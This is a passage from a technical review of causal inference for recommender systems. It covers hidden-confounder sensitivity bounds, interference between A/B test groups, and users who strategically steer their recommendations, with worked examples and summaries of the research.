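The analyst can look up these rates in the log. Zhang and colleagues' identifiable deconfounder does the same thing with many features. A neural network estimates the hidden trait from the exposures and the proxies. A second model predicts reactions given that trait, and the system averages these predictions over the trait's possible values.

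Their identification theorem needs six assumptions. Three are standard: the recorded reaction is the one the user would have to that exposure, nothing beyond the hidden trait confounds the log, and every exposure has support at every value of the trait. The other three concern the proxy and the exposure model:

- The proxy has no effect on reactions except through the trait. This fails if somebody who has just bought an expensive coat doesn't want another.
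- The data determine the hidden trait, apart from how the model labels its values. This requires an exposure model of the right form.
- The proxy varies enough with the trait. A spending record that cannot separate the comfortable from the very rich won't help if they react differently.

Exposure to other films can also serve as a proxy, as Wang and Blei argue in *Multiple Causes* (2019). Suppose another group of viewers saw the same film but had a different history, and half of them have the trait. If the other films don't change how people rate this one, 33% of that group should like it under the first model and 78% under the second. The two-model example therefore works only if reaction rates can differ between viewing histories. Zhang and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper that only exposure to the item itself affects a rating, and that assumption would be enough to resolve their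 example.

This makes the deconfounded recommender more defensible than the example suggests, although it still needs a correct exposure model. The assumption is also more plausible for two unrelated films than for a film and its sequel, or for the tenth video on the same subject in one evening.

### Limiting the strength of a hidden confounder

In *Comment* (2019), a response to Wang and Blei, D'Amour remained sceptical about using the deconfounder for single estimates but thought it could help with sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis calculates how much a conclusion would change if an unknown confounder had a given strength. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) traces the idea to the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues, who used it in the 1950s debate over smoking and lung cancer.

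A common version is the marginal sensitivity model. Let p be the propensity that an analyst estimates from recorded features, and p* the true propensity given the hidden confounder as well. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The model assumes that the true odds of exposure differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor G:

1/G ≤ ( p* / (1 − p*) ) / ( p / (1 − p) ) ≤ G

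If p is 0.5, the estimated odds are 1. With G = 2, the true odds are between 1/2 and 2, so the true propensity is between 1/3 and 2/3. The IPS weight for that row, which would otherwise be 2, can be anything from 1.5 to 3. In general, the weight w = 1/p* satisfies

1 + (1/p − 1)/G ≤ w ≤ 1 + (1/p − 1) · G

For a rarer exposure with p = 0.1, the same G allows weights from 5.5 to 19.

In the keen-and-casual log, where counting puts every propensity at 0.5, the possible click rates for always showing one item are:

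| G | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 32% |
| 2 | 9.8% to 19.5% | 24% to 48% |
| 9 | 7.2% to 51.7% | 17.8% to 62.2% |
| No limit | 6.5% to 56.5% | 16% to 66% |
| Truth | 25% | 20% |

(These ranges also use the fact that correct weights must average 1 over the whole log. With no limit on G, they are the Manski bounds.)

An analyst who chose G = 2 would find B's lowest possible value above A's highest and wrongly conclude that B is better. The ranges begin to overlap only when G reaches about 2.5, and the true propensities of 0.9 and 0.1 require G = 9, but the analyst could not tell from the log that 2 is too low.

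*Causal Rule Ensemble* (2020) therefore uses such a parameter to see when the qualitative conclusion changes, not to measure the confounding in a dataset. For this log, a careful report would say that B looks better unless a hidden factor changes the odds of exposure more than about 2.5-fold.

### Training against the worst case

A recommender has to produce one ranking, so a range of possible values isn't enough. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis*, introduced the Robust Deconfounder, which trains a model to do well under the worst weights within the range. Despite the name, it doesn't try to infer the confounder. Training alternates between finding the allowed weights that make the model's total error largest and adjusting the model to reduce that error:

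minimize over models: max over allowed weights of (1/N) · Σ w(u, i) · e(u, i)

The sum covers the rated items, e(u, i) is the prediction error, and N is the number of user-item pairs. *PUID* also uses this form. Squared errors are never negative, so in the worst case every weight is at the top of its range, which is p + (1 − p) · G times the ordinary IPS weight. With G = 2, this factor is 1.99 for a propensity of 1% and 1.9 for a propensity of 10%. Multiplying all the errors by nearly the same number hardly changes which model fits best, so where propensities are low, the method should behave much like ordinary IPS.

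The choice of weights matters more in two variants. The doubly robust variant weights the difference between actual and predicted errors, which can be negative. Another variant subtracts the errors of an existing benchmark model, so the worst case puts high weights on items where the new model does worse than the benchmark and low weights where it does better. If the weighted total is still negative, the new model beats the benchmark under every allowed set of weights, at least on the training data. *Cross-Head Attention Uplift Network with Inverse Propensity Score under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) instead adds a penalty intended to keep the weights jointly feasible.

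*PUID* objects to using the same G for every user and item, because hidden confounding probably matters more where recorded features are sparse. It gives each pair its own limit:

G(u, i) = α · (information about exposure from user features) + β · (further information from item features)

Here information means the reduction in uncertainty about whether the user was exposed to the item. But this formula contradicts *PUID*'s argument that hidden confounding should be weaker where recorded features predict exposure well, because G(u, i) increases with how much the features predict. If they predict nothing, the formula gives G = 0, although G cannot be less than 1. The researcher also chooses α and β, so the overall size of the bounds is still an assumption.

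### Results on randomly chosen items

Zhang and colleagues compared several of these methods on the coat and song datasets and on a larger one from the video app Kuaishou. They trained the models on ordinary interactions and tested them on random items. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the items people like are nearer the top of the list:

| Method | Coats | Songs | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
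| Matrix factorization | 0.552 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| IPS | 0.545 | 0.549 | 0.370 |
| Robust Deconfounder | 0.545 | 0.555 | 0.369 |
| Deconfounder of 2018 | 0.551 | 0.568 | 0.375 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method without proxies | 0.526 | 0.641 | 0.407 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method with proxies | 0.574 | 0.646 | 0.409 |

The 2018 deconfounder roughly tied with plain matrix factorization, a much weaker result than it showed originally. The proxy method performed best on all three datasets. For songs and videos, however, about 94% of its gain over matrix factorization remained without the proxies, so most of the improvement probably came from a more flexible neural network. The proxies made a large difference only for coats, the smallest dataset.

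*PUID* reports better results for robust training. Its main measure is the chance that a system ranks an item the user liked above one the user disliked, where random ordering would score 0.5:

| Method | Coats | Songs | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.663 | 0.593 | 0.745 |
| Robust Deconfounder | 0.667 | 0.610 | 0.757 |
| *PUID* | 0.676 | 0.614 | 0.766 |

The gains are small, and the paper reports them without margins of error. In the doubly robust version, the Robust Deconfounder did worse than the ordinary method on songs. On videos, both robust methods did worse than the ordinary one by another measure of ranking quality. The two papers' results conflict on whether the Robust Deconfounder beats plain matrix factorization on coats and songs, perhaps because they used different base models and data preparation.

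A good score on random items is evidence that a recommender predicts well, but it doesn't show whether the assumed confounding was realistic, because a model can also improve through a better network or a more suitable penalty. Zhang and colleagues also used 30% of the random data to tune their models, which a company could do only if it had collected some randomized data.

### Choosing G

The log doesn't determine G, so analysts often compare the hidden confounder with recorded features. *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data* (2024) leaves out one recorded feature at a time, treats it as hidden, and measures how strong a confounder it would have been. In one of the paper's drug comparisons, only a hidden confounder stronger than every recorded feature could have explained away the estimated effect.

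For example, a site might show item A on 60% of phone visits and 40% of desktop visits, with equal numbers of each. Without the device column, an analyst would estimate a propensity of 0.5, or odds of 1, for every visit. The true odds are 1.5 on phones and 1/1.5 on desktops, so hiding the device would require G = 1.5. If the conclusion holds up to G = 2.5, a hidden factor would have to be considerably stronger than the device to overturn it.

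Such an analyst would still be wrong in the keen-and-casual example, because keenness requires G = 9. The comparison is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the log omits no stronger confounder. Those reasons are weak if the engineers dropped a feature that the logging policy relied on heavily.

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) shows how much judgment goes into comparing hidden confounders with recorded ones. For general outcomes, the strongest recorded confounder was total device usage. For an outcome specific to the new product, the recorded features were weak predictors, so using them as the benchmark would have understated the possible bias. The study instead took its benchmark from the strength of device usage as a confounder for the general outcome. Its method also requires an assumption about how strongly the hidden confounder's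 effects on exposure and on the outcome are correlated. The possible bias is far smaller at a correlation of 0.1 than at one near 1.

For some logs, no finite value of G is large enough. *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that worst-case methods are valid only if the true propensity stays within a finite distance of the estimated one. If a deterministic ranker used an input that is missing from the log, each item's true propensity given that input is 0 or 1. The odds for an estimated propensity of 0.5 then differ from the true odds by an infinite factor, even if the missing input is an ordinary one.

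## How test groups affect each other in a Google experiment

A company can remove hidden confounders by running an A/B test, which assigns each user an algorithm at random. But the result may not predict what will happen when everyone gets the new algorithm, because the two test groups can affect each other. This can happen even if no users know each other, because both algorithms usually learn from the same log.

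In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google, found signs that test groups affected each other on a recommender system with millions of users. The test assigned whole countries, not individual users, to the old or the new algorithm, and the new one boosted recently published content. Relative to the period before the test, engagement with new content was higher in control countries whose users had similar tastes to users in treated countries, even though the control algorithm had no such boost.

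To measure this overlap, the researchers gave each country an exposure score based on earlier engagement:

exposureᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · zⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = Σₖ vᵢₖ · vⱼₖ

Here vᵢₖ is how much country i engages with item k, and zⱼ is 1 if country j is treated and 0 otherwise. Engagement with new content rose roughly linearly with exposure in control countries, but barely changed with exposure in treated countries, which already had the boost.

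The paper plots these relationships but gives no slopes, so it doesn't show how far off the test result was. The correlation could also have another cause. The experiment chose the treated countries at random, but it didn't randomize how much each country has in common with the rest of the world. A country where people watch a lot of foreign videos would have a high score almost regardless of which countries were treated, and its viewers might have turned to new content anyway because of a worldwide hit. The flat line among treated countries is some evidence against this, since a worldwide hit should have affected them too. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison is not rigorous evidence.

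The exposure score is an assumption about how one country's assignment affects another. In *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings*, Schröder, Oprescu and colleagues (2026) point out that if the score is wrong, the analyst can no longer identify the effects from the data. They calculate bounds on the effects instead. For a score that counts all neighbours equally, for example, the analyst states how far each neighbour's true weight might differ from the average. Their method requires a fully known network, whereas Brennan and colleagues had to infer theirs from past engagement.

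### Learning from the other group's data

The explanation that Brennan and colleagues propose is symbiosis bias. Treated users see more new videos, and their reactions go into the shared log. Both algorithms retrain on that log, so the old algorithm also learns which new videos are good and starts recommending them to control users with similar tastes. The control group thus gets the discoveries without having to sit through the failures. (The A/B test that Merkov and colleagues simulated had this problem as well as confounding.)

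Amazon has better evidence of how much test groups can affect each other. In *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments*, Musgrave, Han and Gupta (2023) tested a change that gave new products more chances to appear in search results. They ran one test that randomized users and another that randomized search queries, so that everyone who typed the same words got the same algorithm. Amazon's ranking depends heavily on how often people have clicked a product after a particular query, so randomizing by query keeps most of what the new algorithm learns within the treated group.

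| Randomized by | Change in all purchases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| User | −0.02% | −0.21% to 0.17% |
| Query | +0.66% | 0.28% to 1.03% |

A company that had run only the first test would probably have dropped the change. But the query test doesn't measure effects on a user's later searches for other things, and it can't be used for a feed, where people don't type queries.

### Why one mixture is not enough

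With interference, each user's result depends on everyone's assignment. Write it as Yᵢ(z₁, …, z_N), where zⱼ is 1 if user j gets the new algorithm and 0 if user j gets the old one. The company wants to know the full-deployment effect:

(1/N) · Σᵢ ( Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0) )

Every result in the test's log comes from a single mixed assignment, so neither term appears in it.

Brennan and colleagues model the dependence like this, leaving aside the size of the catalogue for now:

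Yᵢ(z₁, …, z_N) = β(zᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · γ(zᵢ, zⱼ)

β(z) is what algorithm z achieves without data from other users, wᵢⱼ is how much user j's data affects user i's recommendations, and γ(z, z′) is what algorithm z gains from data that algorithm z′ generated.

Suppose the result is minutes viewed per day, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each user. The old algorithm achieves 10 minutes by itself and would gain 5 more if all its data came from the new algorithm. The new algorithm might achieve 8 minutes by itself and gain up to 5 more from its own discoveries. Or it might achieve 9 by itself and gain up to 3 more from the old algorithm's records of established favourites, but nothing from its own data.

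| New algorithm benefits from | Old for everyone | Old group in a 50/50 test | New group in a 50/50 test | New for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own discoveries | 10 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 13 |
| The old algorithm's data | 10 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 9 |

In both cases, the new algorithm trails by 2 minutes in the test, but launching it would add 3 minutes in the first case and subtract 1 minute in the second. Adding users to the same 50/50 test would not distinguish the cases, and neither would knowing the old algorithm's figure from before the test. A different split would, if the model is right. With a quarter of users on the new algorithm, those users would average 9.25 minutes in the first case and 11.25 in the second.

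### How a worse algorithm can win

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) examines when a shared log makes the worse algorithm win a test. It covers algorithms that repeatedly choose among a few items of unknown quality, and measures their regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best item.

A greedy algorithm always chooses the item with the best average so far. Suppose it has two items, which succeed 80% and 20% of the time, as in the paper's simulations, and it tries each one once. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the good item fails and the bad one succeeds. The good item's average is then zero and the bad item's will always be above zero, so the algorithm never tries the good item again and loses 0.6 successes per visit on average. Its expected regret is at least 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 per visit, or 24,000 over a million visits.

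If the greedy algorithm shares a log with one that explores, the other algorithm keeps trying the good item and its average recovers. The greedy algorithm then switches to it. Li and colleagues prove how regret grows with the number of visits T:

| | Alone | Sharing a log |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | Proportional to T | Never exceeds a constant |
| Algorithm with well-tuned exploration | Proportional to log T | At least proportional to log T |

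When the number of visits, T, grows a hundredfold from 10,000 to a million, log T grows by only half. The exploring algorithm's true advantage is therefore very large and grows with every visit, while the test shows a small advantage for the greedy algorithm. The greedy algorithm needs only enough data on the best item from the exploring algorithm, and the number of showings required grows only with log T.

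Exploring too much, unlike exploring too little, doesn't reverse the test's result, because the algorithm bears the loss from its extra exploration whether or not it shares a log. If regret grows in proportion to the square root of T for one such algorithm and to log T for another, the test will on average rank them correctly.

These proofs assume a fixed set of items whose quality never changes and is the same for every user. They show that a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens on real platforms, where the old algorithm has years of data and new items arrive all the time.

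Li and colleagues propose a warning sign that companies can look for as they gradually raise a new algorithm's share of traffic. If giving more traffic to the apparent winner lowers the average result across all users, the test may have picked the wrong algorithm. In the viewing example, the overall averages would be:

| New algorithm benefits from | 25% on new | 50% on new | 75% on new |
|---|---|---|---|
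| Its own discoveries | 10.75 | 11.5 | 12.25 |
| The old algorithm's data | 11.25 | 11.5 | 10.75 |

The old algorithm wins the 50/50 test, but in the first row the average falls whenever that algorithm gets more traffic, so the warning is correct. The second row also triggers a warning, since the average falls from 11.5 to 11.25 when the old algorithm's share rises from 50% to 75%. But there the old algorithm is better, and the average falls only because a mixture of the two beats either one alone. Li and colleagues prove that the rule works for the pairs of algorithms they study, and they recommend treating a warning as a reason to investigate. Their analysis starts each traffic share with an empty log. A real log would still contain the earlier exploration, so the decline might take a while to appear.

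### Competition, stock, creators and friends

Test groups can also affect each other without sharing training data. Suppose 100 creators split a million views equally, and a test boosts half of them. The boosted creators might get 12,000 views each and the others 8,000, an apparent gain of 50%. If the platform boosted everyone, each creator would get 10,000 views again.

In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Recommender Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of competition on the short-video platform of Weixin, the Chinese messaging app. They compared an ordinary test on creators with a more demanding design that divided both viewers and creators into three separate worlds. One world ran the ordinary test, and each of the other two ran a single algorithm for everybody. The ordinary comparison could be badly biased, and for some results it had the wrong sign. Zhan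 and colleagues got close to the three-world benchmark using only data from the ordinary test, by modelling which video the system picks when treated and untreated videos compete for the same slot. Their model takes the available videos as given, so it leaves out any change in what creators make.

Limited stock has a similar effect. If a new algorithm is better at steering people to the best flats on a rental site, treated users will book flats that control users would otherwise have taken. Both the treated group's gain and the control group's loss make the new algorithm look better in the test, though a full launch might not increase bookings at all. Advertisers' budgets are limited too, so money spent on one group is not available for the other. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, cites marketplace studies in which the bias from interference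 was as large as the treatment effect.

Creators who adapt to an algorithm can bias a test in the other direction. Few will redesign their work for an algorithm that reaches 5% of the audience, but many may once it reaches everyone. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe a new format for thumbnails, the small pictures that represent each item in a feed. The company launched it in two phases, for different groups of users. Tests before each launch showed no significant effect, but analyses afterwards showed an improvement. Zheng and Zhao suggest that creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the format, and that the algorithm then showed the more successful items more often.

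This is weak evidence because the paper gives no figures and doesn't say what the company compared the later results with. The season or another product change could have caused the improvement, or the effect may have been there all along but too small for the tests to detect. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, give somewhat better evidence from a Google test that kept two sets of creators apart. The lead of the group with more exposure for new and little-known videos grew steadily, which they attribute partly to its creators making more videos that found an audience.

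Test groups can also affect each other through friends, since control users may engage with a post because a treated friend liked it. Assigning whole countries to test groups, as in the Google test, reduces this spread but doesn't eliminate it. Zheng and Zhao add that a feature for playing together may fail in a small test because too few treated users are online at once.

### Keeping the groups apart

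The most obvious remedy for symbiosis bias is to train each algorithm only on its own group's data. In the viewing example, each algorithm would then have half the data it would have at full deployment. If the new algorithm benefits from its own discoveries, it would average 10.5 minutes against 10 for the old one. The test would now correctly show that the new algorithm is better, but it would measure the gain as 0.5 minutes instead of 3. This error arises because having less data hurts the two algorithms by different amounts. It tends to be worse when one group is much smaller, so some companies compare two equal groups and leave everyone else out.

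Separate training also makes results erratic. Si simulated tests in which both groups had the same algorithm, so any significant difference was a false alarm. At 95% confidence, about 5% of tests should produce false alarms, but with separate data 60% to 94% did, depending on the measure. The two models became different because they learned from different users, and the usual standard error doesn't account for this.

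Assigning clusters of similar users, such as countries, lets both algorithms keep all the data. The remaining bias depends on the ties between clusters, and the Google result suggests that ties between countries matter. The main drawback is lower precision. If a test assigns a million users in 100 equal clusters, and everybody in a cluster tends to change together, the standard error could be up to 100 times as large as in a test on individuals. Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues at LinkedIn note that cluster tests of effects on creators lose power as the network between creators and their audience gets denser.

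A user-corpus co-diverted experiment splits the items as well as the users, and each group of users can see only its own group's items. Su and colleagues keep the shares of users and items in proportion, for example by matching 5% of users with 5% of the videos. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue, each video would get too little extra attention for the test to show an effect. They also put all of a creator's videos in the same group. This design can measure changes in the catalogue, which an ordinary test can't do because both groups share one catalogue.

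The flaw is that each group has fewer items to choose from. Brennan and colleagues model this by adding a term δ(zᵢ) · M to each user's result, where M is the number of items and δ is what an algorithm gains from each extra item. An even split then adds M · (δ(0) − δ(1)) / 2 to the bias. An algorithm that is unusually good at finding obscure videos will therefore look worse than it should.

Brennan and colleagues compared these three designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the rate at which people took up an algorithm's recommendations in an ordinary test was nearly ten times the true rate. All three designs reduced this bias. With the main settings, splitting users and items did best and clustering did worst, but clustering was the only design that didn't introduce a new bias in the opposite direction.

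### Weighting the shared log

Si proposes keeping the shared log but giving its rows different weights for each algorithm. A small model estimates the probability that a row came from the treated group, given the features of the user and the item. The weight for training the new algorithm is

P(treated | x) / p

where x stands for those features and p is the share of users in the treated group. Suppose a 50/50 test compares a new formula that shows long videos on 60% of visits with an old one that shows them on 40%. Long videos make up half of the shared log, and 60% of those rows come from the treated group. Each long video gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and each short one 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which restores the 60/40 mix that the new formula produces.

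In Si's simulations, with 1.28 million users per test, the errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos were:

| Training data | Average error, half of users treated | Average error, a fifth treated | False alarms with identical algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | +1.8 points | +1.7 points | 4% |
| Separate | −0.3 points | −1.9 points | 94% |
| Weighted | +0.2 points | +0.2 points | 45% |

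Weighting removes most of the bias, but because of the false alarms, an analyst still couldn't trust the usual confidence intervals for this measure. The false alarm rates were 9% for viewing time and 11% for completed videos. The company also has to train two full models plus the one that produces the weights. The weights can only reproduce the data that the new algorithm generates during the test, so they leave out videos that would have become popular, or that creators would have made, if everyone had been using the new algorithm.

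### Filtering rows in advertising auctions

In advertising auctions, a row exists only if the company's bid won. If the old model bid more than the new one would have, the shared log may contain an impression that the new model would not have bought. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026), from the Seoul advertising company Dable, filters out such rows. It keeps a row from the old model only if the new model ranks the same ad highly enough and would not have bid much less. A middle setting, for example, requires the ad to be in the top half of the new model's ranking and the new bid to be more than half of the old one.

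They first tried this in a simulation, where they could compare each model's choices with those of a model trained alone on all the traffic. By a standard measure, the distance between the choices was 6.6 when the models shared every row and 0.80 when they were trained separately. Keeping only the 22% of the old model's rows where both models ranked the same ad highest reduced the distance to 0.51, and it was smaller than with separate training in all ten runs.

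A live trial with one advertiser then compared five versions for three days, each with a fifth of the traffic. The reference version had trained on data from two days when it had all the traffic, so the aim was for the other versions to match its cost per click, not beat it.

| Training data | Cost per click (local currency) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| All rows shared | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
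| Separate | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Filtered by bid | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |
| Filtered by bid and ad | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 |

The filtered versions came closest, but every interval overlaps with the reference's, so the trial can't establish that filtering works better. The best filter also differed between settings. Only the ad rule mattered in the simulation. In the live trial, filtering by bid alone came closest on cost per click, and the combined filter came closest on click rate. Oh and colleagues therefore advise each company to search for its own setting. But to check a setting on live traffic with their method, a company has to give the new model all the traffic for a few days, and it could learn much of what it wants to know about full deployment directly from those days.

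## Users who steer their recommendations, in a music player experiment

Keeping test groups apart doesn't help if users adjust their behaviour to the algorithm. Such "policy-reactive" users may skip a song they enjoy because playing it might lead the algorithm to recommend many similar songs, and the skip looks like dislike in the log.

Steering by users is hard to detect on a live platform. When a company changes its algorithm, people see different items, and they may also form different ideas of how the algorithm works. Either could explain a change in their behaviour. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, separated the two with a music player they built. They told participants different things about the algorithm, while the player chose songs at random for everyone.

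### Looking one song ahead

Their model has two kinds of user. A naive user responds to each recommendation Z with the behaviour B that gives the most enjoyment at that moment, U(Z, B). A strategic user considers a series of T recommendations and maximizes the expected total:

E( U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) )

Later recommendations depend on earlier behaviour according to the user's beliefs about how the algorithm works. With T = 1, there are no later recommendations to influence, so the two users behave alike.

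Suppose a pop song comes on. The user would get 3 units of enjoyment from this song, but usually gets 1 from other pop songs and 5 from jazz. One more song will follow. The user expects it to be pop if the algorithm treats their response to the first song as approval, and jazz if it doesn't.

| Response to the pop song | Total if listening counts as approval | Total if only a thumbs-up counts |
|---|---|---|
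| Listen and press thumbs-up | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Listen and press nothing | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Skip | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

A strategic user who thinks that listening counts will skip the song. If the same user thinks that only a thumbs-up counts, they will listen to the song and press nothing. A naive user listens in both cases. The strategic user's choice depends on how they think the algorithm works, not on how it actually works.

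### The same songs with different instructions

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and analysed 657 of them, leaving out those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions, with songs drawn at random from a bank of 196 popular songs in 16 genres. Participants could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead within it.

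The researchers told a random half of the participants that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. In the model, the first group has a longer future to plan for.

After a warm-up session, each participant got one of three sets of instructions, again at random. One said that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long people spent on each song. The third only asked participants to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. The effects on the number of likes and dislikes in the second session were:

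| Instruction | Comparison group | Change in likes and dislikes |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm tracks likes and dislikes | No description | +2.9 |
| Algorithm tracks listening time | No description | −3.0 |
| Personal recommendations will follow | Study of general tastes | +3.6 |

Participants told about likes and dislikes used them 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those told about listening time. That is a ratio of 1.8, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9, which matches its regression estimates. The instructions also affected who gave feedback. In the first group, 4% used the buttons at most once, compared with 23% in the second.

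People who expected personal recommendations also went through songs faster. They made 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song than the others did, and 20% of them spent less than ten seconds on the average song, compared with 11% of the others. This fits the idea that they were giving up some enjoyment to show the algorithm more of their tastes.

The descriptions of the algorithm had much less effect on listening time, and the average didn't change significantly. People who were told that listening time mattered varied it more between songs, as they would if they were lingering on favourites and leaving other songs quickly, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

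The descriptions did not have a significantly different effect on people who expected recommendations and people who did not. This fits the model badly, because a strategic user should care how the algorithm learns only if it will later recommend something. Cen and colleagues suggest that participants brought habits from real music services, where steering improves later recommendations. Participants who thought they were helping a study of general tastes may instead have used whichever signal the researchers had said they would read. In either case, behaviour depended on what participants believed about the algorithm, but the experiment is weaker evidence that planning ahead was the reason.

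### Other explanations for the behaviour

Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't fully explain the results. First, each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they could hardly have guessed that the researchers were comparing people who expected recommendations with people who didn't. Second, behaviour that the instructions never mentioned also changed. For example, people who were told about listening time used the like button less, and people who expected recommendations clicked the player's other controls more. Third, expecting recommendations led to 5.6 extra fast skips among participants under 35, but only 1.3 among older participants.

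The first two reasons are fairly persuasive. The third is weak, since age groups could differ in how they try to please a researcher just as they differ in how they steer an algorithm. A milder form of the objection also remains, which is that people who expect to evaluate recommendations at the end may pay more attention and click more without trying to influence what they get.

The laboratory setting leaves other questions open. Real platforms seldom tell users what they track, so people have to work it out from experience, and many may get it wrong or never try. Because the songs were random, participants could not learn whether their attempts to steer were working. On a real service, they might give up after a week or become much better at steering. The experiment measures average effects, so it can't show how many people steer or whether steering gets them better recommendations.

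A survey after the experiment suggests that steering is common outside the laboratory. When asked whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it, 47% of respondents described doing so, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These shares are rough because the classification was unstable. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as steering had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points between sessions. The question also gave examples of steering, which may have prompted people to agree.

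Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) found a similar figure in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, where about 60% of 100 American TikTok users said they did things to shape their future feed. Both samples came from paid online task sites, whose workers may know more about algorithms than most people. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view, that users will mostly pick whatever they like best.

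### Correct propensities and the wrong reactions

For an analyst of logs, it matters little why people adapt. Let Y(a; π₀) be a user's reaction to item a while the logging policy is running. With correct propensities, full support and no confounding, the propensities cancel as before, and the average IPS estimate is

E( Σₐ π(a | x) · Y(a; π₀) )

The true value of the target policy has Y(a; π) in place of Y(a; π₀). Even if the same people visit under both policies, the bias is therefore

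E( Σₐ π(a | x) · ( Y(a; π₀) − Y(a; π) ) )

This bias doesn't depend on the propensities, so better propensity estimates can't reduce it. IPS replaces the old policy's choice of items with the new policy's, but keeps the reactions people had under the old policy.

The music experiment is an example of this if we treat two of the descriptions as two policies. The songs were randomized, and both policies show every song with the same probability, so support is perfect and every weight is 1. But an analyst with a log from the listening-time group would predict 6.4 likes and dislikes per session under the other policy, which is 45% below the true figure of 11.7.

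In the pop-song example, the log would not even rank the songs correctly, because their counts would not all rise in the same proportion. A strategic user with those tastes always skips the song under a system that learns from listening. IPS therefore predicts that this user would never play it under a replacement that learns only from thumbs, but the user would play it every time.

An A/B test records reactions to the new policy, but the people in the test may not know that anything has changed. Someone who has learned over several years that playing one song brings ten similar ones will probably keep skipping songs for a while. A short test therefore records reactions to the new recommendations that are still shaped by beliefs about the old ones. Cen and colleagues add that even a real rise in likes can be misleading, because people may like the new recommendations less and be pressing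 the like button more often to change them.

### How a small change can have a large effect

Steering sometimes helps the platform. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, describe a film service that recognizes only three types of user: those who like horror, comedy or everything. Suppose it has ten films of each kind, and a user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. If the user clicks on all ten, the service classifies them as liking everything and shows both kinds equally, so the user enjoys half of what appears. If the user never clicks on a comedy, the service shows almost only horror, and the user enjoys about 80% of it. The service's click rate also rises from 50% to about 80%.

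The log now contains no clicks on comedies. If the service considers showing fewer toxic films, and these include most of this user's favourite horror films, it will predict a loss of clicks based on the log. But the user could respond by clicking only on comedies. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry prove that in some cases like this, the service predicts a loss when it would gain.

Their more general theorem assumes that the platform has some chance of showing each item and can model any pattern of user behaviour almost exactly. Even so, for any logging algorithm there is an arbitrarily similar algorithm, and a user whose reaction makes the platform's prediction badly wrong. In some cases, the error is nearly as large as possible. The prediction fails because a slight change in the algorithm can make a completely different strategy best for the user. With naive users, the error shrinks towards zero as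 the platform's models become finer.

The theorem shows that such failures are possible, not that they are common. It also assumes users know the algorithm exactly. The paper suggests that imperfect knowledge would make matters worse, but it could also make them better, since users can't react to a small change they don't notice.

Haupt and colleagues show that steering can hide the tastes of smaller groups especially. In their model, the system records what new users consume for a while before choosing what to recommend. With values close to those in the paper's example, a user with niche tastes who also enjoys mainstream items gains 0.3 units of enjoyment from consuming them at the start. But doing so creates a 19% chance that the system will misclassify the user as a member of the majority and serve content worth 1.8 units less. The expected loss of about 0.35 units exceeds the gain, so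 the user skips every mainstream item. In the log, people with niche tastes then appear to dislike things they enjoy.

People can also steer their recommendations for reasons other than getting items they enjoy more. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who cut back on recommended content to stop it from shifting their opinions. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), users in the majority give high ratings to items that a minority prefers, so that the system learns to recommend those items to the minority. An analyst who treated these ratings as sincere would misjudge the majority's tastes.

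### Models that change their own data

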